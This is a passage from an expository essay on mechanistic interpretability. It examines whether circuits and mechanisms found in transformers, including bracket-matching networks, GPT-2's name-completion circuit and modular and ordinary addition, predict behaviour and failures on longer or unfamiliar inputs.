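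Heads can also change their role between the two kinds of input. Of the heads that favoured rule-breaking positions only when a string ended with too many closing brackets, a quarter consistently favoured them in the test strings, where the bracket counts are equal. When the researchers instead grouped the networks by what their heads did on ordinary strings, the ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule in both groups. On ordinary strings, the ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so the heads would have seemed unimportant in an ablation study limited to those strings.

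## The case against trusting a mechanism beyond the data it was found on

An explanation of a network is simpler than the network, so it always leaves something out. Researchers check whether the omissions matter by comparing the explanation with the network on a set of inputs, usually ones similar to the training data. Sceptics point out that a component with almost no effect on the output for those inputs may determine the output for others. An explanation can therefore pass every test on short inputs and still be wrong about long ones.

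### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by comparing simplified versions of trained networks with the originals. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening brackets. Their accuracy was perfect on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on more deeply nested strings.

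The mechanism looked simple. The first layer attends broadly to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. To study the matching, Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys, which are vectors of 32 numbers. One method keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most across 1,000 training strings. Another clusters the vectors and replaces each with its cluster's centre. They also replaced softmax with hard attention, which requires no data.

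The simplified network, which kept only four directions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often failed on new patterns where the original still worked. Clustering had a similar effect. A researcher who relied on either version would have predicted failures that the original didn't have. The version with hard attention matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a researcher who relied on it would have missed some of the original's failures. In some of those cases, the original gave the right bracket the highest score but put too much weight on other positions.

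One of the strongest directions separates odd depths from even ones, which is useful because the number of brackets between an opening bracket and its partner is always even. The simplified versions kept this coarse information but lost finer distinctions between depths, which familiar strings apparently seldom require.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying a head changed the predictions more in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The largest gap came from a head that helps to copy words from earlier in the text. When they simplified it, predictions of repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no gap on more deeply nested Java. Their one test of length used networks trained to translate instructions into commands, on examples of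 up to 26 tokens. The gap on longer examples, of up to 40 tokens, was small but consistent.

Defenders can reply that the explanation in words, "find the last open bracket at this depth", passed these tests, and only the compressed versions failed. Friedman and colleagues also suggest that the gap might shrink if researchers fitted the simplification to unfamiliar data too. But researchers would need that data in advance, and the explanation would no longer be a prediction about it.

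### Explaining the mistakes

An explanation may account for a model's right answers but not its wrong ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations account for each. Their main example is GPT-2 small supplying the other name in a sentence, as in the one where Ben gives a book to Anna. Earlier work had traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads that seems to find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

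Researchers test a model circuit by replacing the activity of the components outside it with averages and checking whether the answer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested the original model circuit, found by hand, and three others found by automated methods. All four agreed with GPT-2 on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts GPT-2 got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, whenever a model circuit disagreed with a wrong answer from GPT-2, it gave the right one.

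A circuit can agree with GPT-2 on almost every prompt and still explain none of its mistakes, because GPT-2 seldom makes any on this task. It chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a program that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time. On inputs longer than those in training, mistakes are often most of what researchers need to explain. A circuit that kept giving right answers there would lead them to predict success at lengths where the network fails.

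Model circuits preserved a smaller share of wrong answers than right ones partly because mistakes are usually close calls, which any small disturbance can tip either way. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B preserved 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were equally close calls. On the name task, the gap remained even among equally close calls. Giving mistakes half the weight in an automated search for a circuit raised its agreement with the model on mistakes from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

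Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding 63 components to the 26-head model circuit, chosen from 3,574 combinations of a head and a position. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the 225 prompts GPT-2 got wrong, and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on those it got right. Random additions with the same structure typically reached about 29% agreement on the mistakes.

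The added heads carry information that the three-step algorithm ignores, including what the person is giving. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, for example, one test replaced the information these heads read from "bone" with information from "snack". Changes of this kind corrected 107 of the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced. This is a good answer to the sceptics because it shows that mistakes can have a traceable mechanism. But that mechanism was found by searching for components that reproduce mistakes GPT-2 had already made, and the original explanation did not suggest that the object mattered.

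### A model circuit that outperforms its model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the same 26 heads on sentences with a few words added so that both names occur twice. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and John then gives a drink to someone the model has to name. The three-step algorithm should fail here, because discarding repeated names leaves none. GPT-2 still prefers Mary to John with a probability of about 89%, and the 26-head circuit prefers her even more strongly. The table shows the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one.

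| Mentions of the right name | GPT-2 small | Model circuit | Circuit's lead as a share of GPT-2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

When a sentence repeats both John and Mary, the model circuit is more certain of Mary than the full model is, because of how researchers test circuits. Only John occurs twice in the original sentences, so the circuit includes the connections that detect his second mention but not the corresponding ones for Mary. During the test, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages. The circuit can then detect that John is repeated but not that Mary is, so it rules out John and outputs Mary. The full model detects both repetitions.

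Nainani and colleagues nevertheless draw an optimistic conclusion. When they searched for new model circuits on the longer sentences, they found all 26 heads again, mostly in their old roles, unlike some heads in the bracket networks of Li and colleagues. The original model circuit has 110 connections, and the new ones added 10 when Mary occurs twice and 20 when she occurs three times. This is evidence that a mechanism can carry over to new inputs. But the researchers found the missing connections only by studying the new sentences, and the right name's lead in the enlarged model circuits was only 77% to 78% of its lead in the full model. GPT-2 also does better when the right name comes first, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain why.

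### Clocks and pizzas

Arithmetic seems a better candidate for a mechanism that extends, because the rules of addition are the same for numbers of every size. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers trained on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 20 gives 7. The networks treat numbers as angles:

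1. For some whole number k, the network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and it represents b in the same way.
2. It combines them using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), which amounts to adding the angles.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only if c is the right remainder.

With a single frequency k, two wrong answers score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The networks add up the scores for several frequencies. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so the right answer has a clear lead in the total. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by ablating parts of these waves.

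The identity in step 2 holds for numbers of any size, but the network has learned a separate vector for each number from 0 to 112. It has no vector for 150, and the mechanism doesn't determine what that vector would be. One of the most complete explanations of a trained transformer therefore makes no prediction for numbers above 112.

A mechanism can also fail to predict accuracy within the range of inputs it was found on. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies networks that first memorize their training examples and only later get new ones right. It reports that the components of the general algorithm appear before that improvement, but noise from the memorized solution outweighs them. A researcher who found the algorithm at this stage could describe it correctly and still wrongly expect the network to work on new examples.

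In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks use the same circles differently. They called the mechanism above the Clock and this other one the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, which is half their sum. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, so the network has to use its other circles. The Clock doesn't have this weakness, so seeing numbers arranged in a circle isn't enough to tell which inputs are hardest for the network.

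Training settings can change which mechanism a network learns, much as starting weights did with the sorting networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm to cover the different mechanisms networks learn for this task. A common description would make explanations easier to transfer between networks. But a description general enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza has to leave out the weak spot that distinguishes them, and failures depend on details of that kind.

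### How language models add

Language models add ordinary numbers, so their mechanism might extend beyond the numbers it was found on. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models place each number on a kind of helix, which combines a line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 37 is at position 7 and 48 is at position 8. Adding their angles gives position 15, which is the same as position 5, the last digit of the sum, 85.

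Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix account of addition by replacing the vector at the last position with one rebuilt from the helix for the sum. At some layers, the helix's nine components preserved the answer better than the 27 directions in which the vectors vary most. In GPT-J, one of the models, they found that attention heads bring both numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. However, they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two numbers.

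If the helix carries over to larger numbers, GPT-J's errors should be most likely in the hundreds digit. All four circles represent 50 and 150 identically, so only the line can separate them, and preliminary results suggest that GPT-J's line is noisy. But GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so the mechanism may not carry over far enough for even this prediction to hold.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that they rely on many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than on a single algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Together these rules favour 158, though none of them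 determines the answer alone.

The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it applies to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Their explanation of the model's mistakes is much weaker. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that more of these neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong. The neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower on those prompts. The circuit containing these neurons accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but the researchers measured this only on prompts the model got right.

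This mechanism gives little reason to expect success on larger numbers. A rule for results between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to a result of 15,000. Llama 3 8B also splits numbers above about 1,000 into several tokens, and the rules don't explain how the model passes a carry from one token to the next. According to both studies, models that store digits separately may work differently.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even results could be implementing a rule or responding to a circular representation of numbers with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a more general result, that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. Extrapolation becomes risky when two algorithms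 both fit the sums up to 99 but give different answers for larger ones.

Sun and Toneva offer defenders a partial way around this problem. Their method judges whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to identify it, by comparing the internal vectors of both networks and of altered versions of each. They tried it on 600 networks built to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, networks that sort averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with networks that count. They did not use the method to compare one network's behaviour at different lengths.

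### Where the causes of failure drop out

Explanations lose the information needed to predict failures at a few recognizable steps:

| Step | What the explanation drops | Failure this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading softmax as selection | The weight on all other positions | Dispersion on longer inputs |
| Treating stored numbers as exact | Rounding | Different counts or positions become equal |
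| Pruning small terms and weak directions | Contributions that are small on the inputs checked | Errors where those contributions are larger |
| Replacing other components with averages | Signals that vary from input to input | Interference from those signals |
| Keeping only prompts answered correctly | The mistakes | Whatever causes them |

Each of these steps can be reasonable on short inputs. With a margin of 5, for example, the wrong positions together get only 9% of the weight in an input of 16 tokens, so a researcher might well call this "selection" and prune their contribution. At 1,024 tokens, that contribution makes up most of the output. Likewise, "compare the average with one half" describes the hand-built majority head at every length, but leaves out the rounding that can make the head fail.

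Defenders of a mechanism can add back the quantities its description left out. They can use the margin to calculate the input length at which the right position no longer gets most of the attention weight, then test the network at that length. They can also run the network at zero temperature to see whether dispersion causes a failure, or in float32 to see whether rounding does. Small terms are harder to add back, because a large network has many of them and short inputs don't show which ones will grow.

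### How the field judges generality

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) largely accept the sceptics' point. They estimate that a model circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They warn that a circuit that is sufficient on test examples may miss edge cases, backup pathways and context-dependent variations. They also note that researchers often report results from narrow sets of inputs and leave out failures.

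Careful work can still produce an incomplete explanation. Chughtai and colleagues extended the account of modular addition to a wider family of tasks, such as combining rearrangements of objects. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, other researchers argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers treat a mechanistic explanation as the best account of the evidence so far, and state what share of the model's behaviour or computation they examined.

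Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations on five qualities: whether they identify the right components, how much of the behaviour they cover, how stable they are, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use them. None is specifically about longer inputs. The stability tests vary the random seed, the settings and the wording of the prompt. The test closest to extrapolation measures whether people who have read an explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who haven't.
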